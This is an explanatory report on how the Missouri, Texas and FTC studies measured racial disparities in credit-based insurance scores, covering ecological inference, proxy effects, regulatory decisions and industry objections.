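Kabler also converted the results to percentiles, which give the headline gap of 38.9 points. The table shows four companies and the average of all 12. R-squared is the share of the variation in ZIP code averages that the minority percentage accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

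| Company | Score percentile at 0% minority | At 100% minority | Gap | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 59.5 | 2.1 | 57.4 | 0.47 |
| C | 59.1 | 5.8 | 53.4 | 0.53 |
| E | 57.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 0.14 |
| I | 50.8 | 33.0 | 17.8 | 0.04 |
| Average of all 12 | 57.3 | 18.4 | 38.9 | 0.23 |

The insurers supplied average scores, so the percentiles appear to rank ZIP codes against one another. Averages vary less than individual scores, so the same gap would probably look smaller if Kabler had been able to rank people. The share of policies in the three worst score bands is easier to interpret. On the fitted line, it rose from 26.8 percent in ZIP codes with no minority residents to 53.0 percent in ZIP codes where all residents were minorities. The gap by income was much narrower. The poorest and wealthiest 5 percent of ZIP codes differed by 12.8 percentiles, and by 7.4 percentage points in the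 share of policies in the worst bands.

Kabler then tested whether other features of the areas explained the racial pattern. He added income, average age, unemployment, renting, urban residence, education, divorce and home values to the regression, and dropped any that had no significant relationship with scores. Minority share remained significant for all 12 companies. Its effect on the average score changed by less than a fifth at eight of them, shrank by 44 percent at company I, and grew by about as much at company G. Income and home values had no consistent relationship with scores once the regression included the other variables.

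Kabler called this a rudimentary causal analysis and did not know why the racial pattern persisted. He suggested that he might have omitted a relevant variable, or that scores might reflect something specific to race, such as poorer access to credit. The controls also measured neighborhoods, and it is hard to tell from a ZIP code's average income whether its Black and white residents earn the same.

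In any case, he did not think the controls decided whether there was a disparity. If discrimination lowers a group's income and low income lowers scores, controlling for income removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. He cited *Thornburg v. Gingles*, a 1986 voting rights case in which four Supreme Court justices wrote that the difference between Black and white voters' choices mattered, not the reasons for it. The analogy is loose, but the distinction between a difference and the reasons for it is useful.

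### What area averages can hide

All of these figures describe places. Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for areas is called ecological inference, and it can be badly wrong. Kabler's report includes the classic example, from a 1950 article by William Robinson. Across the 48 contiguous states, those with more foreign-born residents had higher English literacy, with a correlation of 0.53. Among individuals, the correlation was −0.11. Foreign-born people were less literate in English, but they tended to live in states where the native-born were unusually literate.

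The same thing could happen with insurance scores. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers in each of two invented ZIP codes, Elm and Oak. Elm has 100 minority customers, and 200 of its 1,000 customers have low scores. Oak has 500 minority customers, and 400 customers in total have low scores. Oak has more minority customers and more low scores, but at least three explanations fit this pattern.

| Explanation | Low scores in Elm (minority / other) | Low scores in Oak (minority / other) | Minority customers with low scores | Other customers with low scores |
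|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has the same rate in both places | 65 / 135 | 325 / 75 | 65% | 15% |
| Neighbors have the same rate, whatever their race | 20 / 180 | 200 / 200 | 37% | 27% |
| Oak's non-minority customers have very low scores | 10 / 190 | 100 / 300 | 18% | 35% |

In the last row, minority customers have better scores than everyone else, and the regulator would see exactly the same totals.

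Statisticians get around this by making assumptions. Goodman's regression assumes the first row, and the neighborhood model assumes the second. In 1997, the political scientist Gary King published a method that lets each group's rate vary between ZIP codes. It assumes the rates follow a two-dimensional bell curve, cut off at the limits that the known totals impose.

Kabler ran all three methods and found King's the most plausible. It estimated that the share of customers in the worst score bands was, on average, 28.9 percentage points higher among minorities than among others, with a range of 14.5 to 47.9 across companies. Goodman's regression gave similar results. The neighborhood model gave much smaller gaps of 5 to 16 points, averaging about 10.

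He drew conclusions only where the three models agreed on the direction of the gap, which they always did. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the gap in Goodman's regression is the slope of the line through the ZIP codes, and the gap in the neighborhood model always has the same sign as that slope. Because low scores were more common in ZIP codes with larger minority shares, both models had to show minority customers doing worse. The models are more useful for showing how much the size of the gap depends on which assumption is used.

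Kabler also published the limits that hold under any assumption, and they are very wide. At company A, between 24.1 and 85.3 percent of minority customers were in the worst bands, against 33.2 to 57.5 percent of others. The data were therefore consistent with minority customers having better scores, though Kabler thought this far less plausible than the models' results.

His averaged figures suggest that he was right. At 75 percent minority, the line puts 46.4 percent of policies in the worst bands. If minority customers there had low scores only as often as customers in ZIP codes with no minority residents, 26.8 percent of the time, they would account for 20.1 of the 46.4 points. The other customers would have to account for the remaining 26.3 points, but they make up only 25 percent of the total. So minority customers there must have had low scores more often than customers in ZIP codes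 with no minority residents, assuming that insurers' customers had roughly the same racial mix as the residents.

The ZIP code data cannot show whether Black and white neighbors had different scores. Everyone in a high-minority ZIP code may have had equally low scores. Even then, minority customers would have had lower scores on average across the state because they were more likely to live in those areas, so the uncertainty is mostly about the size and cause of the disparity. The individual records that Texas and the Federal Trade Commission later used supported Kabler's conclusion that minority customers had lower scores.

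### The industry's objections

Missouri's governor, Bob Holden, immediately called for a ban on insurance scores (Claims Journal, 2004). The insurer trade association PCI called the study "fatally flawed" because it used ZIP code totals and ignored customers' losses (PropertyCasualty360, *Insurer Orgs Snarl At Mo. Credit Score Attack*, 2004). The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, also objected to the lack of individual data (Canadian Underwriter, *U.S. insurers lash out on credit scoring report*, 2004).

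The complaint about losses was accurate, since Kabler wrote that he had not examined whether scores predicted claims. He had not examined prices either. His study could establish a disparity in scores, but not unfair discrimination in the insurance sense, which depends on expected losses. PCI replied that scores predict risk whether an area has many minority residents or few, but this does not dispute the disparity.

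Miller and Smith, the actuaries who wrote the industry's EPIC study, made a more specific objection. The Virginia State Corporation Commission quotes their argument that scores vary far more between individuals than between the averages for different groups. They expected an analysis of individuals to show "virtually no relationship between insurance scores and race or income." They were right that individuals vary a great deal, and later studies found only weak or inconsistent links with income, but they were wrong to expect virtually no relationship with race.

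Regulators also disagreed. Maryland's insurance administration criticized the Missouri study, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurer Credit Scoring Debate Heats Up* (2004). Maryland analyzed insurers' ZIP code data itself that year and decided it could not determine the effect on minority customers, because insurers did not collect data on race or income. That reason is odd, since the ZIP code method is meant to work without such data.

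Kabler answered some of the technical criticisms in *A Reply to Criticism of the Missouri Department of Insurance Study* (2004). He had already addressed the main one in his original report, where he argued that area differences mattered in their own right. He reasoned that the law on redlining protects neighborhoods, and that courts had let white residents sue when a business treated their area worse because of its racial makeup. This is a good defense of the ZIP code results but not of his estimates for individuals. The criticism continued, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2005) still maintained that opponents of credit scoring lacked credible evidence.

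### Why the two states disagreed

Virginia and Missouri seem to have asked different questions. Kabler spoke to Virginia's analysts and learned that they had based their conclusion on R-squared. They wanted to know whether scores were precise enough for an insurer to single out minority customers on purpose. Kabler gave an example in which 60 percent of minority customers and 30 percent of others have poor scores. An insurer that rejected everyone with a poor score would turn away many white customers, so the score would be an imprecise tool for redlining, but minority customers would still be twice as likely to be rejected.

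Missouri's results show that R-squared can be low even when the gap in scores is large. At company E, the minority percentage accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in scores between ZIP codes, yet the fitted gap was 45.6 percentiles. R-squared was below 0.3 for nine of the 12 companies, so someone who looked only at R-squared could have reached Virginia's conclusion about most of Missouri's insurers.

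The data may have differed too. Virginia appears to have used one vendor's scores and decade-old census figures, while Missouri had scores for the insurers' own customers. Virginia's files may have shown a gap like Missouri's four years earlier, but it didn't publish enough to tell. The bureau repeated its conclusion in the 2016 report, again without the supporting figures.

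## Matching policies to official race records in Texas

A regulator had to know each policyholder's race to compare the scores of Black and white neighbors. In 2004 the Texas Department of Insurance got most of this information from the state's driver records. The resulting database was apparently the first to link each person's score, claims and race.

### An earlier study without race

In 2002 Bill Ratliff, then lieutenant governor of Texas, asked a University of Texas research bureau whether credit history was related to car insurance losses. The legislature paid for the work, which reportedly cost $60,000 (Claims Journal, 2003). For *A Statistical Analysis of the Relationship Between Credit History and Insurance Losses*, Kellison, Brockett and colleagues (2003) asked the insurers that made up the top 70 percent of the state's market for random samples of policies from early 1998. Most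 of these insurers were not yet using credit scores in pricing then, so their premiums did not already reflect credit. Five insurers sent 175,647 policies, and ChoicePoint found enough credit information to score about 87 percent of the customers.

The researchers used a relative loss ratio, which is a policy's loss ratio divided by the average for the company that sold it. Without this step, one company with low-scoring customers and heavy losses could have made scores and losses appear linked. A group with average losses for its premiums has a relative loss ratio of 1.0. The ratio was 1.53 for the tenth of customers with the lowest scores and 0.75 for the tenth with the highest.

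Only 12 percent of policies in the lowest tenth had a relative loss ratio above 1.0, against 9 percent in the highest.

The researchers had no data on race or income. They wrote that measuring the effect on particular groups "would require a different study and different data."

### The 2003 law

The legislature ordered such a study a few months later as part of a compromise. The House had added a total ban on credit scoring to Senate Bill 14, while the Senate's version allowed scoring with some restrictions, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas House Bans Credit Scoring in Regulation Bill* (2003). A conference committee dropped the ban and let the insurance commissioner limit how much scores could affect prices, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Senators to File Bill Banning Use of Credit Scores* (2005). The law also required a report by January 1, 2005, covering any disproportionate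 impact on groups defined by income, race or ethnicity.

The Texas Department of Insurance did not expect a particular answer when it adopted its first rules under the law in November 2003. In the adoption notice, *28 TAC §§5.9940 & 5.9941*, it told people who called scoring discriminatory that scientific studies had not conclusively established a disproportionate effect on minority or low-income customers, and it promised to look into the question.

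The university researchers had relied on companies that agreed to take part. The department regulated the insurers and could demand their records through a special data call. Texas also already had race records for most of the people it needed, in the Department of Public Safety's driver database.

### How the department built its data

The Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) draws on premiums, claims and rating information from six leading insurer groups. The data covered about two million policies, mostly issued in 2001, of which about 1.2 million were car policies and 800,000 were home policies. The department did not formally audit the files, but it checked them against figures the insurers routinely reported. Two universities and the state's Office of Public Insurance Counsel reviewed the work, and the insurers did not see the details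 before publication.

Like the FTC's car data, the files covered only insured people, so the gap between racial groups could have been wider among applicants than among customers.

Each insurer's score vendor, or the insurer itself, then looked up customers' credit records from around the time of the 2001 policy and scored them with the insurer's current model. These scores may therefore differ from the ones used to set the customers' prices. Some customers had no credit record that the vendor could find, or too little credit history for a score, and the department put them in a separate category.

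To find each customer's race, the insurance department sent names, addresses, birth dates, driver's license numbers and Social Security numbers to the Department of Public Safety. About 80 percent of car customers matched, but just under 60 percent of home customers did, because one insurer could not supply some of the identifying details. The insurance department could not say whether unmatched customers had typical scores for their race. The car data included 390,439 unmatched customers out of about 2.06 million, more than twice the number identified as Black.

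The driver records had no category for Hispanic people and generally listed them as white. The department therefore used a list of Hispanic surnames that the Texas secretary of state relied on to decide who should receive Spanish-language materials. It moved almost 459,000 people with these surnames from the white group to a new Hispanic group and added about 226,000 more whose race was missing from the driver data.

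A surname is an unreliable guide to whether someone is Hispanic, for example because people may change their names when they marry. The department acknowledged that it had probably miscoded some people in both directions. These errors would usually make the gap in scores look smaller. Suppose that 10 percent of the people coded as Hispanic were really non-Hispanic white, and 5 percent of those coded as white were really Hispanic. If the miscoded people had typical scores for their true group, a real gap of 20 points would appear as 17.

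The surname list also put unmatched people with Hispanic surnames in the Hispanic group, while other unmatched people stayed "unknown." As a result, about a third of the Hispanic group had no race in the driver data, while the Black and white groups included no such people. If unmatched people tended to have unusual scores, the comparison between white and Hispanic customers would be biased in a direction that is hard to guess.

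Income was the weakest match, and the only one for which the department still relied on area data. It assigned each customer the median income of their ZIP code from the 2000 census, then grouped customers at cutoffs of roughly $20,000, $32,000 and $48,000. A poor household in a wealthy ZIP code therefore counted as upper-income. Very few customers lived in ZIP codes in the lowest income group.

### Scores by race, income and age

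The department published its first results on December 30, 2004. In every data set, Black customers' average scores were worse than white customers', by roughly 10 to 35 percent depending on the insurer, and Hispanic customers' were roughly 5 to 25 percent worse. Asian customers' averages were about the same as white customers' or slightly worse.

Percentage differences in scores are hard to interpret because the scale is arbitrary. If two groups average 600 and 480, the second is 20 percent lower. Adding 400 points to everyone's score would not change any customer's rank, but the second group would then be only 12 percent lower. The models used different scales, so some of the spread between 10 and 35 percent may come from the scales rather than the size of the disparity.

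The department also showed which customers fell into each score range, and this comparison avoids most of the problem. The table gives approximate figures for one car insurer, excluding customers of unknown race.

| Group | Share of all customers | Share of the worst score range | Share of the best score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13% | 33% | 2% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 28% | 5% |
| White | 63% | 35% | 90% |

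Black customers of this insurer were about four and a half times as likely as white customers to have scores in the worst range, and Hispanic customers were between two and three times as likely. These figures describe the extreme end of one company's scores, and the gaps in the middle were smaller. White customers were still the largest group in the worst range, by a small margin.

Average scores generally rose with the median income of the ZIP code. In about half of the data sets, customers from moderate-income areas were also more common in the worse score ranges, but in the other half the mix of incomes barely changed across ranges. The department found smaller differences by income than by race, but it measured race for individuals and income for neighborhoods, which biases the comparison toward a larger difference by race. Customers aged 30 and under had the worst average scores, and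 those over 70 had the best. The department examined race, income and age separately, so its figures do not show how much of the racial gap would remain among people of the same age or income.

The department estimated from insurers' rate filings that when companies adopted or expanded credit scoring, prices rose or fell by up to 40 percent for about 90 percent of car insurance customers, and by more for almost 10 percent. It did not measure prices by race or report how many of the customers facing increases were Black or Hispanic.

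Complaints did little to reveal the disparity. The department received 40 complaints about credit in 2000, more than 600 in 2002 and about 300 a year after that, in a state where six insurer groups alone had two million policies.

### Claims after adjusting for other factors

Customers with poor scores also had more claims, but the first report compared scores and claims without adjusting for other factors. Young drivers, for example, have low scores and crash more often, so inexperience might explain part of the link. The second report, which state insurance commissioner Jose Montemayor (2005) sent to the legislature on January 31, tested this.

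The department's analysis covered four car insurers and two home insurers. For car insurance, it looked only at liability coverage, which pays for injury and damage that the driver causes to others. For each insurer and type of coverage, the department fitted separate generalized linear models for the number of claims and their size. The car models adjusted for where the customer kept the car, driving record, driver's age, level of coverage, multi-car and car-and-home discounts, and "class," which combines age, gender, marital status and use of the vehicle. The home models adjusted for location, fire protection, construction type, insured value, deductible and the car-and-home discount.

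In every case the score still helped predict how many claims customers would have. The tenth of customers with the worst scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims experience of the tenth with the best scores, and adjusting for the other factors did not change the size of the difference. For car insurance, class was the strongest predictor, and the score was about as important as driving record or location. The department checked the results with a traditional actuarial method that did not require choosing a probability distribution.

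The results for home insurance were less clear. The score ranked fourth among predictors of how often customers filed claims, but first when the department excluded water damage and weather claims. According to Smith (2005), in *Naked City*, state senator Rodney Ellis had asked that month, "Do tornadoes avoid people with good credit scores?" The rankings suggest that the score was mainly useful for predicting other kinds of claims, though the department drew no firm conclusion from them. A wave of mold claims and a few very large losses had distorted the data.

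For car insurance, the department found little or no evidence that the score predicted claim size, although Kellison and colleagues had found that it did. The results may differ partly because the department capped every car claim at the state's minimum coverage (for example, $20,000 for one person's injuries), which would hide any link between scores and very large claims.

Wu and Birnbaum took the result as a sign that low scorers were more likely to file claims, not that they suffered greater losses. They theorized that wealthier people pay for small losses themselves. That is plausible for a homeowner with a leaking roof, but it fits the car results less well, because another person usually files the claim on liability coverage and the driver at fault has less say in whether they do.

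### The commissioner changes his mind

Montemayor wrote in his letter that when he began the study, he suspected that the link between scores and risk might be superficial and that other variables might account for it. If so, he reasoned, he would have had evidence that the score was a surrogate for a factor that insurers could not lawfully use. That evidence would have let him ban scoring or set the allowable price difference at zero.

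The second report changed Montemayor's mind because the score still predicted claims after the department adjusted for the other variables on its list, which did not include race. If race were related to claims for reasons those variables missed, a score that stood in for race would also have kept its predictive power. The test could show that the score was not redundant, but it could not show that none of the information it added came from race.

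The department had race, score and claims for the same people in its database, so it could have measured the proxy effect directly, but neither report includes such a test. The Federal Trade Commission published one two years later.

A rough calculation suggests that race could not explain the whole pattern. Black and Hispanic customers together made up 61 percent of the worst score range in the table and 7 percent of the best. If scores predicted risk only through race, these customers would need about twice the claims of other customers with the same driving record, location and class for low scorers' claims to be 1.5 times as high as high scorers', and about three times the claims for a ratio of 2. Differences that large seem unlikely, but a smaller proxy effect would be consistent with the Texas results.

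Montemayor's legal argument depended on distinguishing unfair discrimination, intentional discrimination, and disproportionate impact. Texas law used "unfair discrimination" in the usual insurance sense, which excluded classifications with actuarial support. Intentional racial discrimination was illegal regardless of the actuarial evidence. The insurance code set no legal threshold for disproportionate impact, an uneven distribution of racial groups across a risk factor. Montemayor could end a practice that involved either kind of discrimination, but he found no legal basis for banning an actuarially sound practice that only had a disproportionate impact. He argued that all risk factors had such an impact to some extent, so a ban on that ground could end risk-based pricing altogether.

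He also argued, much as Virginia's regulator had, that the score was not a precise indicator of race. That has little bearing on whether minority customers paid more on average.

Montemayor was less certain about policy than about law. He acknowledged that, unlike a driving record, the score had no obvious causal link to risk, and wrote that if scoring only divided Texans, "its continued use to any degree may simply not be worth it." If legislators wanted to end it, he recommended phasing it out gradually, because a sudden ban would raise premiums for very many customers.

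### The missing cap

The department's November 2003 rule required only that price differences be actuarially sound and supported by data. It did not set the limit on those differences that the legislature had called for. Consumer groups objected that the legislature had clearly asked for a cap, and suggested limits from zero to 40 percent.

The department proposed an amendment that December, but it lapsed six months later. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Subchapter U. Use of Credit Information or Credit Scores* then proposed keeping prices within 10 percent of what they would be without credit information, with larger differences allowed if the insurer justified them. By January 2005 Montemayor had turned against a cap. He wrote that it would have only a "visual effect," giving the public the impression that any disproportionate impact had been corrected, and that he had no objective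 way to choose the number.

Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, who had complained about the missing cap when the first report came out, also called scoring "21st century redlining," Claims Journal reported. After the second report, he still maintained that the score was a proxy for race, and asked why states should let insurers use indirectly a factor they could not use directly, according to *Insurers stand by rating criteria* (Tuckey, 2005). His question was a good one, but he had no more evidence on the proxy effect than Montemayor did.

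### The legislature keeps credit scoring

Three Texas legislators, one of them a Republican, filed bills to ban scoring in 2005. At a House committee hearing, a police officer testified that his wife's cancer bills had ruined the couple's credit, and that his home insurance then rose so much that he had to sell the house. Legislators repeatedly asked witnesses when their troubles had occurred. Most had occurred before the 2003 law, which included protections for people whose credit had suffered from events such as illness or job loss. Insurance Journal's *Texas House Committee Hears Testimony on Insurance Score Ban* (2005) also reported that legislators pressed a ChoicePoint representative for the error rate in its scores, and he could not give one. The committee made no decision.

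No ban became law. That year, the same legislature enacted the Texas Insurance Code's *Credit Scoring and Credit Information* chapter, which lets insurers use scoring "except for factors that constitute unfair discrimination," an exception that lawyers later argued over in *Ojo v. Farmers*. The chapter makes public the scoring models that insurers file with the department and requires the department to post the study online. It also repeats the instruction to set allowable price differences. The rule on those differences, the Texas Administrative Code's *Differences in Rates Charged Due Solely to Difference in Credit Scores*, still had no numerical limit in March 2025.

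Insurers feared that Texas would influence other states. Hays reported in *Key Texas Credit Scoring Study Due* that Joseph Annotti of the trade group PCI had said the outcome there could be a "watershed event." By June 2005, legislators in 24 states had introduced 67 bills on credit scoring that year. Only two had passed, both relatively favorable to insurers. Tuckey reported that all sides were now looking to the Federal Trade Commission to settle the matter. Robert Detlefsen, of a national insurers' association, expected it to find the same racial disparity as Texas, but he believed that earlier court decisions accepting a "legitimate business justification" would protect the practice.

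## Testing whether the score stands in for race: the FTC study of 2007

In its 2007 study of car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission tested whether the score stood in for race, which the Texas reports had not done, and concluded that it did so only to a small degree. The commissioners voted 4 to 1 to issue the report, according to the FTC's announcement. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour doubted any conclusion drawn from data that insurers had chosen to hand over.

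### How the FTC built its database

The five insurers' data covered 1.4 million policies and 2.3 million cars. Many of the customers had never had an insurance score, so ChoicePoint calculated one for each policy afterwards. It scored only the first person named on the policy and applied that score to every car on the policy, even if somebody else did most of the driving.

To save money, the FTC sought race records for only 400,000 of the policies. It took every policy with a claim and a random selection of the rest, then weighted the records to correct for the imbalance. The credit bureau Experian found a Social Security number or full birth date for 324,563 of the policyholders. The Social Security Administration, which asks people about their race when they apply for a card, found 308,746 of them in its files. After dropping records that lacked a location, a score or a usable answer about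 race, the FTC had 275,509 policies to analyze.

The data on race had a serious gap because the application form offered only "White," "Black" and "Other" before 1981, and more than half of the people with a usable answer had filled in only that version. Among people who had filled in both versions, hardly any who chose "Black" on the old form chose something else later, so the FTC counted everyone who had chosen it as African American.

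For the rest, the FTC estimated the probability that each person belonged to each racial or ethnic group. It used people who had answered both the old and new race questions to work out how the old answer, gender, country of birth, a Hispanic surname and the racial makeup of the census block predicted the new answer. A person with an 85 percent chance of being non-Hispanic white, a 10 percent chance of being Asian and a 5 percent chance of being Hispanic was counted as three records, weighted 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The race data are therefore more reliable for Black customers than for Hispanic or Asian customers.

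The sample also underrepresented minority customers. Black customers made up 4.3 percent of it but 8.4 percent of US car owners in the 2000 census, and Hispanic customers made up 2.8 percent against 7.8 percent. The FTC weighted the records to match the census, first by neighborhood and then by race, so the average Hispanic customer's record counted nearly three times. Heavy weights let a single record distort a result. In one comparison, a Black customer with a high score, a very large claim and a short time on the policy pushed up the estimated risk of everyone in the same group and score band. The estimate was close to neighboring estimates only after the FTC dropped that customer.

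Finally, the FTC used two Section 6(b) orders to get claims records from CLUE, a database in which ChoicePoint collects claims from most major car insurers. With these records, the staff could see each customer's earlier claims, including some with other companies, and check the five insurers' reported claims against a separate source.

### The gaps in scores

The FTC ranked all the scores from lowest to highest and divided them into tenths. If a group's scores were distributed like everyone else's, 10 percent of its members would fall in each tenth, and its median member would be at the 50th percentile.

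| Group | Share in the lowest tenth | Share in the highest tenth | Percentile of the median member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 26% | 3% | 23rd |
| Hispanic | 19% | 5% | 32nd |
| Asian | Near 10% | Near 10% | 52nd |
| Non-Hispanic white | Near 10% | Near 10% | 54th |

More than half of Black customers had scores in the lowest quarter. The gap by place of birth was much smaller. The median customer born abroad was at the 44th percentile, and the median recent immigrant at the 39th.

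Black and Hispanic customers lived in poorer neighborhoods than white customers. Hispanic customers were also younger, with a median age of 42 against 48, and Black customers were more often women. All of these traits were associated with lower scores. But when the FTC adjusted for age, gender and neighborhood income, the median Black customer's score rose only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th, and the median Hispanic customer's from the 32nd to the 37th. Individual income or savings might explain more of the gap than the neighborhood medians the FTC had to use.

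Customers without scores probably added little to the score's effect as a stand-in for race. The FTC estimated from census blocks that Experian could find no credit report for 9.7 percent of Black customers, 9.2 percent of Hispanic customers and 7.8 percent of white customers. The predicted risk of these customers was about 6 percent higher in a model that included credit than in one that did not.

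### From scores to predicted claims

A gap in scores matters to customers if it changes what they pay. The FTC had the premiums, but in 2000 and 2001 insurers were still introducing scores and seldom applied them to existing customers, so most of the premiums probably did not reflect credit scores. The data did not show which ones did.

The FTC therefore compared predicted claims instead of prices. It predicted the cost of each customer's claims under the four main types of coverage, using every risk factor except the score. It then repeated the prediction with the score included and compared each customer's two totals. Adding the score shifted predicted costs between customers without changing the overall sum. Predicted cost fell for 59 percent of customers, with a median drop of 13 percent, and rose for the other 41 percent, with a median increase of 16 percent.

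| Group | Share whose predicted cost rose | Change in the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 64% | +10.0% |
| Hispanic | 53% | +4.2% |
| Asian | 34% | −4.9% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 38% | −1.6% |

The increase for Hispanic customers was less than half the increase for Black customers, although the two groups' scores were not so far apart. The FTC traced this difference to other parts of the model. Without the score, the model treated customers as risky if they had joined the company recently or bought little liability coverage, and both were common among Hispanic and Asian customers. Adding the score reduced the weight of these traits.

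These figures reflect the effect on prices only if premiums are proportional to predicted claims, an assumption the FTC thought reasonable in a competitive market. The FTC also thought the figures probably overstated the effect of scores up to then, because many existing customers had not yet been rated on credit. The figures could understate the effect at a company that charged low scorers more than their claims justified, and the method could not detect such overcharging.

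### What happens when a model leaves race out

The FTC's main question was how much of the score's predictive power was a proxy effect. Statisticians call the underlying problem omitted-variable bias.

The size of the error follows a formula. Call the score's estimated effect in a model without race the short coefficient, and its effect in a model with race the long coefficient. Then:

short coefficient = long coefficient + (effect of the omitted trait on claims × association of the trait with the score)

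Suppose an insurer's customers have either low or high scores. One racial group makes up 30 percent of the low scorers and 5 percent of the high scorers, a difference of 25 percentage points. Within each race, low scorers cost $80 a year more than high scorers. Members of the group cost $40 a year more than other customers with the same score, for reasons that the model does not measure. A model that omits race would estimate the gap between low and high scorers as $80 + ($40 × 0.25) = $90. The extra $10 is the proxy effect, one-ninth of the apparent effect of the score.

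In the formula, the proxy effect is zero if members of the group cost the same as other customers with the same score, however far apart the groups' scores are. It is also zero if the group costs more but has the same scores as everyone else. At the opposite extreme, if the long coefficient is zero, the score predicts claims only because it sorts customers by race.

### Scores and claims within each group

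The FTC began with that extreme case. If a score only sorted customers by race, it could not separate Black drivers who cost more from Black drivers who cost less. So the staff estimated the relationship between scores and claims separately for each racial group, and assumed that every other risk factor worked the same way in every group.

Claims costs generally fell as scores rose, in every group and for every type of coverage. The trends were uneven because the sample had few minority customers, and fewer still with high scores. The result was weakest for Asian customers, the smallest group, for whom the difference in costs between the bottom and top tenths of scores was statistically significant only for comprehensive coverage. The FTC found the same pattern in low-, middle- and high-income neighborhoods.

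This is good evidence that the score is not purely a stand-in for race. The score could still be a partial proxy, because a score can predict claims within each group and also capture some of the difference between groups.

### Average claims by group

The FTC then looked for differences between groups that the score could pick up. It fitted models with all the ordinary risk factors plus race and neighborhood income, but without the score. The table gives each group's claims cost compared with that of non-Hispanic white customers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

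| Coverage | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.17* |
| Bodily injury liability | 1.48* | 1.25* | 1.11 |
| Collision | 1.43* | 1.33* | 1.30* |
| Comprehensive | 1.63* | 1.45* | 0.96 |

These figures are the differences that remained after the FTC adjusted for the risk factors it could measure, some of them badly, so they do not show that race causes claims. Its only measure of local risk came from property damage claims, which are a poor guide to theft, a major part of comprehensive coverage. The FTC cited Justice Department figures showing that Black and Hispanic people were much more likely than white people to be victims of car theft. Part of the 63 and 45 percent differences probably reflects the risk of theft where people parked.

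Neighborhood income mattered much less. The only large difference was for comprehensive coverage, where customers in low-income areas cost 16 percent more than those in high-income areas.

### Adding race to the model

The last test measured the proxy effect directly. For each type of coverage, the FTC fitted one model with the score and the ordinary risk factors, and another that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. The table shows how many times as much the lowest-scoring tenth of customers cost as the highest-scoring tenth in each model. The last column shows how much of the extra cost disappeared in the second model. For bodily injury, the lowest tenth's extra cost fell from 120 percent to 110 percent, so 10 of the 120 points disappeared.

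| Coverage | Without race and income | With race and income | Share of the extra cost that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | 1.70 | 1.73 | None |
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

To check whether these changes were due to chance, the FTC drew 500 new random samples from its data and refitted both models on each. The drops for the lowest tenth were statistically significant for the three coverages where the ratio fell.

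Property damage claims illustrate the formula. Asian customers were the only group with significantly higher claims, and their scores were about average, so the score could not act as a proxy for being Asian. Black customers' claims cost slightly less than those of white customers with the same score, so the ratio rose a little when the FTC added race to the model.

The collision result can be roughly reproduced by hand. In the FTC's figures, Black customers made up about 22 percent of the lowest-scoring tenth and 2.5 percent of the highest, and Hispanic customers about 15 and 4 percent. In the model with both race and the score, Black customers cost 26 percent more than white customers for collision, and Hispanic customers 24 percent more. (Both figures are lower than in the previous table because the score now accounts for part of the difference.) The racial mix therefore raises the average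 cost of the lowest tenth by about 9 percent and that of the highest tenth by under 2 percent, making the lowest tenth look about 7.5 percent more expensive by comparison. Because the model multiplies its factors, dividing 2.03 by 1.075 removes the proxy effect and gives about 1.89. The FTC got 1.93, probably because the other risk factors in its model, such as location, already captured some of the link between scores and race. The same calculation for comprehensive coverage gives 1.73, against the FTC's 1.74.

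### How small the proxy effect was

The FTC then calculated how the proxy effect changed each group's total predicted claims. It took the score's weights from the models that included race and used them in the models that did not. This kept the score's correlation with race out of its estimated effect without using race to predict anyone's claims.

With the original weights, scores raised predicted claims by 10 percent for Black customers and 4.2 percent for Hispanic customers. With the corrected weights, the increases were 8.9 and 3.5 percent. The proxy effect is the difference, 1.1 percentage points for Black customers and 0.7 for Hispanic customers.

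Suppose that a group's average premium without scores is $1,000 and that premiums follow predicted claims exactly. Scores then add $100 to the average Black customer's premium and $42 to the average Hispanic customer's. The proxy effect is the part of the increase that disappears when the model accounts for race. It is $11 for Black customers, about one-ninth of their increase, and $7 for Hispanic customers, about one-sixth of theirs. The word "small" describes only the proxy effect, and the other $89 of the increase for Black customers remains after the model accounts for race.

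The change also varied around the average. For comprehensive coverage, more than a fifth of the extra cost assigned to the lowest tenth of scores disappeared. Black and Hispanic customers were most common in that tenth.

The FTC ran the same test on four other risk factors, and three of them had some proxy effect. Using the local risk measure raised Black customers' predicted claims by 5.4 percent, or by 4.7 percent once the model accounted for race. For Hispanic customers, the increase fell from 3.3 to 2.2 percent, a larger drop than the credit score's. Past claims and years with the company had smaller proxy effects. These results make it hard to single out credit as a proxy for race, but they could equally be a reason to examine pricing by location more closely.

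### Harbour's dissent and the majority's reply

Three of the other commissioners answered the dissent in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch, 2007), writing that they had confidence in the process and the results. The fifth commissioner, Leibowitz (2007), noted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* that the data came mainly from insurers that had chosen to submit them, but thought the analysis still made a substantial contribution. He called the gaps in scores "a disturbing reminder" and the results "no cause for celebration."

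Harbour mainly objected that the FTC could have compelled insurers to supply data but did not. The agency had sent Section 6(b) orders to 99 oil companies for a study of gasoline prices after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and had subpoenaed 78 drug makers for a study of generic drugs. For the insurance study, she wrote, it had relied only on public data and on what the industry was willing to give. This was slightly overstated, since the Social Security records were not public and the CLUE records came through 6(b) orders, but she was right that the industry supplied the core policy data voluntarily.

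Majoras and colleagues replied that the reliability of the data mattered more than how the agency had obtained them, and that orders could not have made insurers supply race data because they had none. The second point is true but doesn't answer her objection, because orders could have produced data from more companies and more detail about how each one used scores, and the FTC could still have obtained race data from Social Security.

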